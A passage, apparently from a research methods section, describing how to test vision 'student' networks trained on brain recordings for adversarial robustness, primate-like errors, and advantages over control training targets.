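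The attacks must be strong enough to find the student's errors. The attacker should know the student's weights, take many small steps from several starting points, and test a range of perturbation radii, up to the point where every student fails. The tests should also include attacks that do not use gradients, because these can reveal when a student only appears robust because its gradients are misleading. An adversarially trained network provides a reference for comparing the students' robustness.

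A test for human-like or monkey-like errors would compare answers picture by picture, on new animals and on kinds of object that were missing from the matching data. Decision-variable correlation suits this test because it compares graded decisions, not just right and wrong answers.

If a student trained to match brain recordings outperforms one trained on shuffled recordings but only equals one trained on pixel similarities, the recordings would have taught it about simple visual resemblance, which can be computed from the images alone. If it outperforms the student trained on pixel similarities but only equals one trained to match another network, the brain is an expensive source of good visual features that are also available elsewhere. The student would have to outperform every control, across seeds and animals, to show that it had learned something from the brain that the other targets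 lacked.
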